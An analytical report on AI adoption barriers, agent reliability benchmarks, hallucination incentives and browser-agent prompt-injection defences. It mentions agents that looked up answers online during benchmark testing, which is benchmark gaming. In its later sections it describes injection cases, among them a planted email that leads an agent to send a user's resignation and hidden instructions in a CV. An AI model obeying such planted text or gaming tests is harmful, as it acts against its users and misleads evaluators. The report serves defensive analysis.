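In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its own interviewing tool to ask 80,508 Claude users what they think about AI. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. Anthropic also paid for a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common concern in that survey, at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

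The two studies' percentages aren't comparable. The American respondents rated their worry about 20 possible harms on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone who chose two or higher. Both the long list and the low threshold raise the percentages. The order of concerns within each study is more informative, and the choice of respondents probably explains much of the difference between the two. Claude users have seen the model make mistakes in their own work, whereas most Americans know AI largely as a possible threat to their jobs, and only about 6% used it every day both at work and at home.

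The interviews also missed people who had already stopped using Claude because of its errors, so they can't measure how many people unreliability keeps away. Anthropic also has an interest in the answers, because it sells steadily improving models and has no reason to mind hearing that its customers want fewer mistakes. It has less to gain from reporting that most of the public fear for their jobs, which makes that result a little more credible.

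Neither ranking shows what would make people use AI more, but another part of the American survey comes closer. YouGov asked how well AI could perform 14 kinds of work and how much AI involvement people wanted in their own jobs. As the claim about deployment predicts, people were more willing to accept AI for the kinds of work they thought it could do well. However, the survey compared different tasks, not the same task before and after AI improved at it. Perceived competence was also clearly not enough for everyone. Three quarters of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. The share was similar for other tasks where they rated AI highly.

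Some of this resistance, such as ethical objections, has nothing to do with performance, and better accuracy won't remove it. Gallup found that nearly half of workers who don't use AI object to it on ethical grounds or worry about privacy and security (Jones, 2026, *Why your employees aren't using AI*).

### Surveys by consultancies and vendors

Consultancies ask about agents more directly than statistical offices do. In McKinsey's 2026 surveys, security and risk ranked first among the barriers to scaling agents, and prompt injection is one of security teams' concerns. *The state of AI in 2026* also reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%.

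Many large firms are evidently overcoming the top barrier or deploying agents despite it. Their agents may have become more secure, or the firms may have limited what the agents can reach or accepted more risk. These explanations would have very different implications for safety research, and the totals don't show which is right. The flat profit figure also casts doubt on the later links in the chain, because customers who see no return may not keep paying for more.

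Other surveys rank skills or culture, rather than the technology, as the main barrier. They include one by Deloitte, another by Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong, and a 2026 survey of data and AI leaders. In a survey of 500 senior UK decision-makers by the data company Snowflake and YouGov, respondents named barriers including a shortage of skilled staff, poor data quality and organisational silos (Milburn, 2026, *AI initiatives in UK businesses*). Snowflake sells software for storing and sharing data, and Deloitte sells advice on training and reorganising staff, so each has a stake in which problems get attention. Their findings may still be right, and the official surveys support them on skills, but a difference in ranking between two such surveys is weak evidence about which problem is bigger.

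### From stated barriers to causes

Even a perfect survey of barriers to AI use would not show what would happen if one barrier were removed. The percentages on DSIT's list of barriers add up to about 314, so the average firm named around three. Suppose a builder's merchant has no use for AI, nobody who understands it and no faith in its answers. If the answers became perfect, the other two barriers would remain and the firm still wouldn't buy it. In Aschenbrenner's terms, the surveys measure how common each constraint is, but not which one is binding. A barrier that only 5% of firms name could matter more than one that 60% name, if it is the last obstacle for that 5%.

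The categories also overlap. A law firm that thinks AI invents too many cases to be worth using could truthfully answer that it has no use for AI. In DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews, the accuracy of output was one of the two most common challenges in using AI safely, even though the survey had not offered it as an answer. Some firms that complained about cost said AI wasn't good value because its output was inaccurate, and those firms might tick "cost" on a questionnaire. Some small American firms also told the San Francisco Fed (2026) that they had decided against AI partly because of accuracy. Distrust of output therefore keeps some firms from using AI, and the official figures probably understate how many.

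People aren't very good at explaining their own adoption decisions either. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected of AI with what happened. By late 2025 firms were predicting their near-term use quite well. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Those were reasons for adopting AI, but firms are probably not much better at explaining why they avoid it.

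Behaviour is more revealing than stated concerns, and it suggests that people will tolerate a lot of unreliability. Most firms DSIT interviewed had some concerns about trust but said these had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. Coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily although the agents still fail at many of their tasks. OpenAI is an extreme case, because it makes the agents and its staff are experts in using them.

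Reliability can still matter to adoption. Programmers can often check code easily by running it and discard it if it fails, so even an agent that often fails can be worth using under review. One would therefore expect unreliable tools to catch on first in coding. Adoption there is a poor guide to adoption in work such as tax advice, where a mistake may not be discovered for years.

Many people also use output without checking it properly. In the DSIT survey, 67% of firms using AI reported significant human input or checking and 17% reported some, but 10% reported only a little and 2% none. Each firm's answers came from the person in charge of technology, who may not know what everyone else does. In the interviews, checking was usually up to whoever had used the AI, and only a few firms had a set procedure. Some didn't check what ChatGPT wrote because they felt no need to.

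Employees often start using AI before their employer has decided whether to adopt it. ONS found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI for work or education in May and June 2026, while only 35% of UK firms with ten or more employees reported using it. In the US, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* confirms that workers sometimes used it without formal adoption. The barriers a firm reports are therefore a poor guide to what affects employees who use AI without asking permission.

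A better study would track what firms allow an agent to do before and after its error rate falls, with its price and other abilities unchanged. The effect would probably differ between users. A bank that reviews every answer might stop reviewing them and give the agent more autonomy. Someone who already pastes answers into emails unread would mainly send other people fewer mistakes.

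## How far reliability has improved, and what improved it

AI agents have become much more accurate over the past two years but only slightly more reliable. Some of the improvement in reliability came from deliberate training, and some was a side effect of more capable models. How much came from each matters for the claim that reliability research makes AI more reliable.

### Measuring reliability

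In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

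Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, they divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How they measured it | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Repeated runs of each task | Little better |
| Robustness | Coping with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy with each disruption, compared with normal accuracy | Already near the maximum on the first two, modestly better on rewording |
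| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures), and the Brier score, which combines the two | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Better calibrated, mixed on discrimination |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | Another model reads the record of the run | Clearly fewer violations |

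The robustness tests leave out attacks such as prompt injection, and "safety" here means only limiting the damage an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks.

The outcome-consistency metric starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. The agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task solved in all five runs scores 1, one solved in four scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one solved in three scores 0.04. A task the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the result is the same each time. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks therefore gets a perfect score, while one with an 80% chance on every task would average about 0.49. The first agent is much easier to use because a firm can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. Using only five runs makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent whose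 success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the researchers' scores. Its least accurate agent completes 17% of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.80, and its most accurate completes 80% with an outcome consistency of 0.85.

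Some of the improvement in calibration may only reflect higher accuracy. An agent that claimed 100% confidence on every task would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it became more accurate, even if it learned nothing about its own limits. The most accurate agent in the tracker has a calibration score of 0.80, the same as it would get by always claiming 100% confidence. But the agent with the best overall reliability completes 75% of tasks and scores 0.93, which accuracy alone can't explain. Evidently, some developers have taught models to judge their chances of success better, while others have mainly improved accuracy.

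Calibration alone also doesn't help a firm decide which results to review. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Telling them apart requires discrimination. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 on this, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Firms that want to stop checking everything need agents that behave consistently or flag their own failures, and progress has been weakest in these areas. Yet McKinsey found that large firms have been scaling agents quickly, so either small gains in reliability were enough for them or something else, such as higher accuracy, drove the growth.

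The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a single task makes up almost 4% of the score in the cleaned τ-bench. The researchers reduced the models' randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge rule violations. On GAIA, some agents went straight to online copies of the answers until the researchers blocked access to them.

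*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes further problems with benchmarks of this kind. On τ-bench's retail tasks, success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. In another study, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks, presumably because refusing the customer was the right outcome. If the cleaned set contains such tasks, an agent could score well on consistency by doing nothing every time.

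Rabanser and colleagues advise firms to demand more reliability as they give agents more autonomy. When an agent works unsupervised, nobody can catch a mistaken refund before it takes effect. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Under the invented prices in the cost model, too, a firm should still review everything at 90%. They suggest that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into live use. They also warn that firms could use good scores to justify deploying too early.

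### Why models guess

Hallucination has a better-understood cause than inconsistency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it begins in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

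A model could still answer "I don't know", but later training often fails to teach this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing earns more on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess when they don't know the answer.

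The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
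| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first two schemes and abstain under the third. Even with a search engine, the model gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a company whose models hallucinate. But experiments that change the rewards in training support their explanation. In *KARL* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, but they stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at high rates. When a right answer scored one point, abstaining zero and a mistake minus one, models often learned to abstain on every question. Most of their answers are wrong early in training, so abstaining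 scores better, and a model that never answers gets no feedback on which questions it could have got right.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Developers therefore seem able to reduce hallucination deliberately, though they have to tune the reward carefully.

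### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of expert questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. A rate of 88% means that the model answered 88% of those questions wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, not that 88% of all its answers were false. The benchmark also has a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the same scheme as a 50% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

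Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, removed questions that had become too easy. The first three models in the table were tested on the original version and the last two on the harder one. The counts per hundred questions were calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, with some rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
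|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, yet it gives a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is less accurate but much more likely to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer. On these figures, Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true of brainstorming but surely not of legal advice.

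A model can avoid hallucinating by rarely answering, so a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that anyone would pay to use it. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. On an earlier edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards.

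### Scale, training and system design

Companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so the evidence on what caused each improvement is mostly indirect.

Scale mostly improves what a model knows. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) linked accuracy to a model's size and the computing power used in pretraining. A model that knows more makes fewer false statements even if it is just as willing to guess. At a constant hallucination rate of 88%, ten more right answers per hundred questions mean about nine fewer wrong ones. Something like this happened between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reported that both had a hallucination rate of 88%, although the newer model knew more. Google DeepMind (2025) found that errors on a separate test of factual memory fell by 35%.

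Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed, but wrong answers fell by over 40%. Larger scale should have added knowledge and so raised accuracy, so Google most likely trained the newer model to abstain more often.

Some training makes models more reliable as a side effect of making them more capable. DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" across ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model and trained to reason step by step, spells the word out and correctly finds one. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for better calibration and fewer rule violations but can't confirm it. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, so better arithmetic could explain part of the drop in violations.

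System design can improve reliability without changing the model. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, each independent of the others, and an automatic test catches every failure. With up to three attempts, the agent succeeds 99.2% of the time. Retrying helps only when failures vary from run to run, so inconsistency is useful to a firm that can check results easily, though it is a nuisance otherwise. The short workflows and human checks that Pan and colleagues found in working agents are also examples of system design, and they owe far more to ordinary software engineering than to AI safety.

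The strongest case for crediting safety researchers is in training, where they helped develop RLHF and Constitutional AI. Kalai and colleagues say both methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite work led by Saurav Kadavath, one of the Constitutional AI researchers, as evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is right. A model needs some such signal to learn when to abstain.

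However, RLHF has made overconfidence worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The newer experiments on abstention build on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, which developers use mainly to make models better at mathematics and code. In such work, contributions to safety and capabilities are almost impossible to separate.

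Work on measuring reliability also has mixed origins. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of much AI safety research, helped pay for the Princeton study, and OpenAI and Google supplied computing credits. Rabanser and colleagues expect evaluations like theirs to be "a basis for accelerating model development", since developers have to know where agents fail before they can build better ones. That expectation describes the first link, though their own results suggest that developers have so far made little use of such evaluations to improve consistency.

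Commercial evaluators now also reward consistency. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts a data-analysis task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 33% of such tasks. A company that wants to rank highly therefore has a reason to work on consistency, even if it employs no safety researchers.

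## Resistance to hidden instructions and access for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests, but a firm that gives an agent access to its email has to consider them. Prompt injection is also a useful case for examining whether there is a link between safety research and access, because some developers publish attack success rates when they decide how much their agents may do. Anthropic says better resistance helped persuade it to release a browser agent more widely. OpenAI offered a browser agent to most of its paying customers at launch, and two months later wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

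### Why harm grows with access

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection, in which somebody types a command into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this doesn't work for language models. A model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden an instruction in hers to approve it, the model may follow it. Developers can train models to give priority to their users, mark outside text as data, or scan it for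 attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever rule them out.

Hidden instructions can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, because an agent can take actions as well as give bad answers. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead.

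Data theft becomes much more likely when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Some security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An agent that lacks either private data or a way to send it out can't leak it, but could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

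The average loss per task is roughly the chance of meeting an attack, times the attack success rate, times the damage from a successful attack. Suppose one task in a thousand exposes an agent to an attack, and 11.2% of attacks succeed. If the agent can leak only a few emails and a successful attack costs $5,000, the average loss is 56 cents per task. If it can also make payments and a successful attack costs $500,000, the average loss is $56, more than the person in the earlier cost model charged for the whole job. Cutting the attack success rate to 1% would reduce that to $5. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for attackers having more reason to target an agent that can do more.

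### Three releases of Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type using its user's logins. In August 2025 Anthropic opened it to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% across 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, and the new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

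Anthropic ran the tests in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked its user before taking risky actions such as publishing or buying something, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. The company also said it wanted to get the attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Its later explanations are more credible because it named this condition before it had the results.

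In November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. With its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, the attack success rate was about 1% against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic says in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that these improvements "informed our decision" to widen access, though it also calls 1% a meaningful risk.

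That caution is warranted, because the 1% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which the attacker eventually got through. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. If all the successes came from a few weak environments, the share of environments breached could be as low as 1%.

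Just over three weeks later, Anthropic extended the beta to all its paid plans. It cited months of real-world testing and let administrators choose which sites Claude could visit, but announced no new attack success rate.

The general release in August 2026 therefore changed how the extension worked more than who could use it. Claude can now approve its own actions. A classifier, which uses the same mechanism as Anthropic's coding tool, compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Anthropic says in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defences "give us the confidence" to make the release.

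| Release | Who could use it | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 test cases | 23.6% before the new safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers, then all paid plans in December | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | About 1% for Opus 4.5 with safeguards |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, now with automatic approval | Test first developed for the pilot | 0% for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, even without added safeguards |
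| August 2026 | As above | Harder attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5: 17.6% alone, 16.7% with the safeguards of November 2025. Opus 5: 3.8% alone, 0% with the new safeguards |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be read as a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. Results for Opus 4.5 show how much the test matters. With the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks on it succeeded about 1% of the time in that month's test and 16.7% of the time in the harder one. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading between the two tests, but the new grading produces fewer false alarms, so it is unlikely to explain the higher figure. The 1% figure measured resistance to the attacks Anthropic was using at the time, and a more skilled attacker could probably have succeeded much more often against the product it was then releasing.

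In the harder test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, before any safeguards were added. The older safeguard, a set of probes that scan web content for attacks, barely helped Opus 4.5. Improved probes and the new classifier together stopped every attack on Opus 5 and all but 0.3% of those on Fable 5. Anthropic checked the remaining successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

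All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the extension, ran the tests and chose the attacks. Anthropic also trains new models on attacks that beat the old ones, so part of the perfect score on the retired test may reflect training on similar attacks. A result of zero does not show that attacks never succeed, since 300 failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of 1%.

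Better resistance probably brought these releases forward. Anthropic set the condition early, widened access as measured resistance improved, and twice credited the improvement for the wider access. But it also had commercial reasons to hurry. Rival browser agents were already appearing in August 2025, and the newer models were better at the work. Anthropic gave no new evidence on attacks when it expanded access in December to include its business customers.

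A version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* that still calls the browser extension a beta lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. For work involving money or important files, the guide recommends watching closely or approving actions by hand. It also describes a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. Users who accepted the risk could therefore give Claude more autonomy without the new classifier, but the classifier made autonomy safer and so easier to offer to cautious users. Automatic approval is the default in the side panel of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

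### Atlas

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Apple computers on 21 October 2025. The same day, it offered Plus, Pro and Business customers a preview of an agent mode that could click and type for them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) mentioned thousands of hours of testing by people trying to break the agent, but it gave no attack success rate and warned that the safeguards would not stop every attack.

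OpenAI relied partly on restricting what the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser could do. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. It also had no access to saved passwords, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it while logged out of their accounts.

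By December, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker found a new class of successful attacks, so OpenAI gave all Atlas users a more resistant model. It then wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams against people. It advised users to stay logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to review their email and take whatever action was needed.

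OpenAI nevertheless kept the agent available, and in February 2026 it made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. As a result, the agent reads more text from strangers. The release notes up to March 2026 don't list any relaxation of the original restrictions.

In July, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. Its stated reasons were commercial rather than about safety. James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browser was much harder than adding features to the ones they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. Atlas was also behind its main rival, Perplexity's Comet, with 20.3% of measured web traffic from agents in May 2026 compared with Comet's 47% or so, according to figures from the security company HUMAN in PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas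 browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*.

The replacement has more access than Atlas had. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new ChatGPT desktop app includes a browser that can log into accounts and download files, and that agents can also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* also lists downloads and account login among the improvements. The replacement therefore drops at least one of Atlas's original restrictions, the ban on downloads.

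OpenAI also offers a browser extension that lets Codex, its coding agent, work on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail and Salesforce. By default, Codex asks before using each new website. Users can switch this off, though OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* labels that setting "Elevated Risk".

Atlas is strong evidence that developers don't need nearly perfect resistance before they release an agent, but weaker evidence that resistance made no difference. OpenAI worked on the problem throughout, and having a more resistant model may have made the company more comfortable with downloads and logins. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that decision to tell.

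### Objections and advice to block agents

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to Anthropic's pilot the day Anthropic announced it. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and said he had trouble imagining a good case for releasing such agents without fully reliable protection. He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but doubted that ordinary users could judge them.

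An average success rate understates the danger of many users suffering losses at once. Attackers choose their instructions deliberately, and one who finds wording that works can put it on many pages and reach thousands of people who use the same agent. The cost calculation above also assumes that somebody can estimate the damage in advance, which few people could do for everything in their email account.

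However, Willison's standard would rule out browser agents indefinitely if David C is right that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. Firms let employees use email even though some fall for scams, and they limit the damage in other ways. Anthropic's 11.2% also came from deliberate attacks in autonomous mode, not from ordinary browsing with confirmations on. Willison's doubt about users is harder to answer, because confirmations protect people only if they read them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who passively click through requests may create only an illusion of oversight.

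In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner wrote that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*). Prompt injection was only one of its reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists agents that book the wrong flights, company data that ends up on an AI provider's servers, and employees who tell the browser to complete their cybersecurity training for them. Most of these problems would remain even if AI browsers resisted hidden instructions perfectly. Gartner expected mistakes by agents to remain a concern and thought that cautious organisations might need to block AI browsers for longer.

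Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, replied that blanket bans rarely last and that firms should assess each product separately. KnowBe4 benefits if companies manage the risk through training, just as Gartner benefits when they seek its advice. Still, Malik's prediction fits what happened at Valere, which banned the OpenClaw agent and then set aside time to find a safe way to use it.

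On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to a passage quoted by TinyFish, a technology newsletter, the agencies advised organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and testing improve. David C goes further, saying that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it may not be a good use for a language model.

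This advice makes resistance commercially valuable, but it also limits how much access agents can gain through resistance alone. A firm that follows the advice will ask what an agent could do after a successful attack, even if the published attack success rate is zero.

### Restricting permissions instead

Restrictions can make an agent fairly safe even if its model is easy to deceive. In the invented example, an agent that can't make payments loses 56 cents a task on average when 11.2% of attacks succeed, while an agent that can make them loses $5 a task even when only 1% succeed. The weaker agent without payment access is therefore safer than the stronger one with it, but the restriction means that someone else has to pay the invoices.

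How much usefulness a firm gives up depends on the job. The following examples are also invented.

| Job | Private data | Untrusted text | Can send or publish | Possible restriction | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices on public websites | No | Yes | Yes | Keep the agent logged out | Almost none |
| Updating an internal dashboard | Yes | Little | Only within the firm | Allow approved sites only | Small |
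| Summarising an inbox | Yes | Yes | No | Block sending and web access | A person has to send any replies |
| Answering customers' emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have a person approve each reply | Much of the time saved |

Web access matters in the third example because an agent can leak information by opening a web address that contains it, so a rule against sending email would not be enough to prevent leaks.

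OpenAI offers a similar trade with Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for business customers in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that the setting is for people willing to trade some functionality for stricter limits, and that most users don't need it. Its protection against prompt injection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but the restrictions remove most of the reasons for having an agent.

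A simpler rule would reduce an agent's privileges whenever it reads something from an outsider. If the agent opens an email from a stranger, it could then do only what the firm would allow that stranger to do. David C calls this approach attractively simple, but The Record reports that its proposer accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that lost access to the calendar whenever it opened a stranger's meeting request would be of little use for scheduling.

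CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to preserve more of an agent's usefulness. It turns the user's request into a short program, which a separate interpreter runs while tracking where each piece of data came from. If a user asks an agent to send minutes to a colleague and the agent finds the address in a stranger's email, a security policy can block the message because of where the address came from. Ordinary software enforces the policy, so the protection doesn't rely on the model noticing the trick. Somebody still has to write policies that block attacks without blocking too much legitimate work.

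Research on designs like CaMeL makes the whole system more robust, which could persuade a firm to deploy an agent even if the underlying model is no better at resisting hidden instructions. A funder who avoided work on resistant models for fear of speeding up deployment would have to consider whether work on permissions has the same effect.

Confirmations and permissions also become harder to manage as agents take on more. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviewing every output becomes impractical for people when several agents work in parallel. It suggests granting permissions only for the duration of a task, but notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from incoming email. Resistance to hidden instructions is therefore likely to matter more as firms try to give agents longer and more varied work.

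High resistance is nearly essential for jobs such as answering customers' emails without review, because any restriction that breaks the trifecta also prevents the agent from doing the job. For most simpler jobs, resistance is one factor among several. A firm can compensate for a weak model with narrow permissions or human checks, or accept the risk, as many Atlas users presumably did. The research therefore affects how soon companies relax the restrictions on browser agents more than whether they release the agents at all.

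Anthropic's releases are the best evidence of such an effect, but they don't show its size, because the company never said what attack success rate would have made it wait. OpenAI has promised to remove the "Elevated Risk" labels once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risks for general use. If it publishes the test results behind each removal, outsiders will see more clearly how much resistance a developer wants before it stops warning its customers.

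## How trust leads to longer unsupervised work

Developers limit what an agent can do, but within those limits users decide how closely to watch it. Heavy users of a coding agent approve fewer of its actions individually, and Anthropic has now made automatic approval the default for many of them. However, people are bad at spotting the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right, so a more dependable agent may get worse supervision.

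### What changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running each command or changing each file, unless the user switched this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

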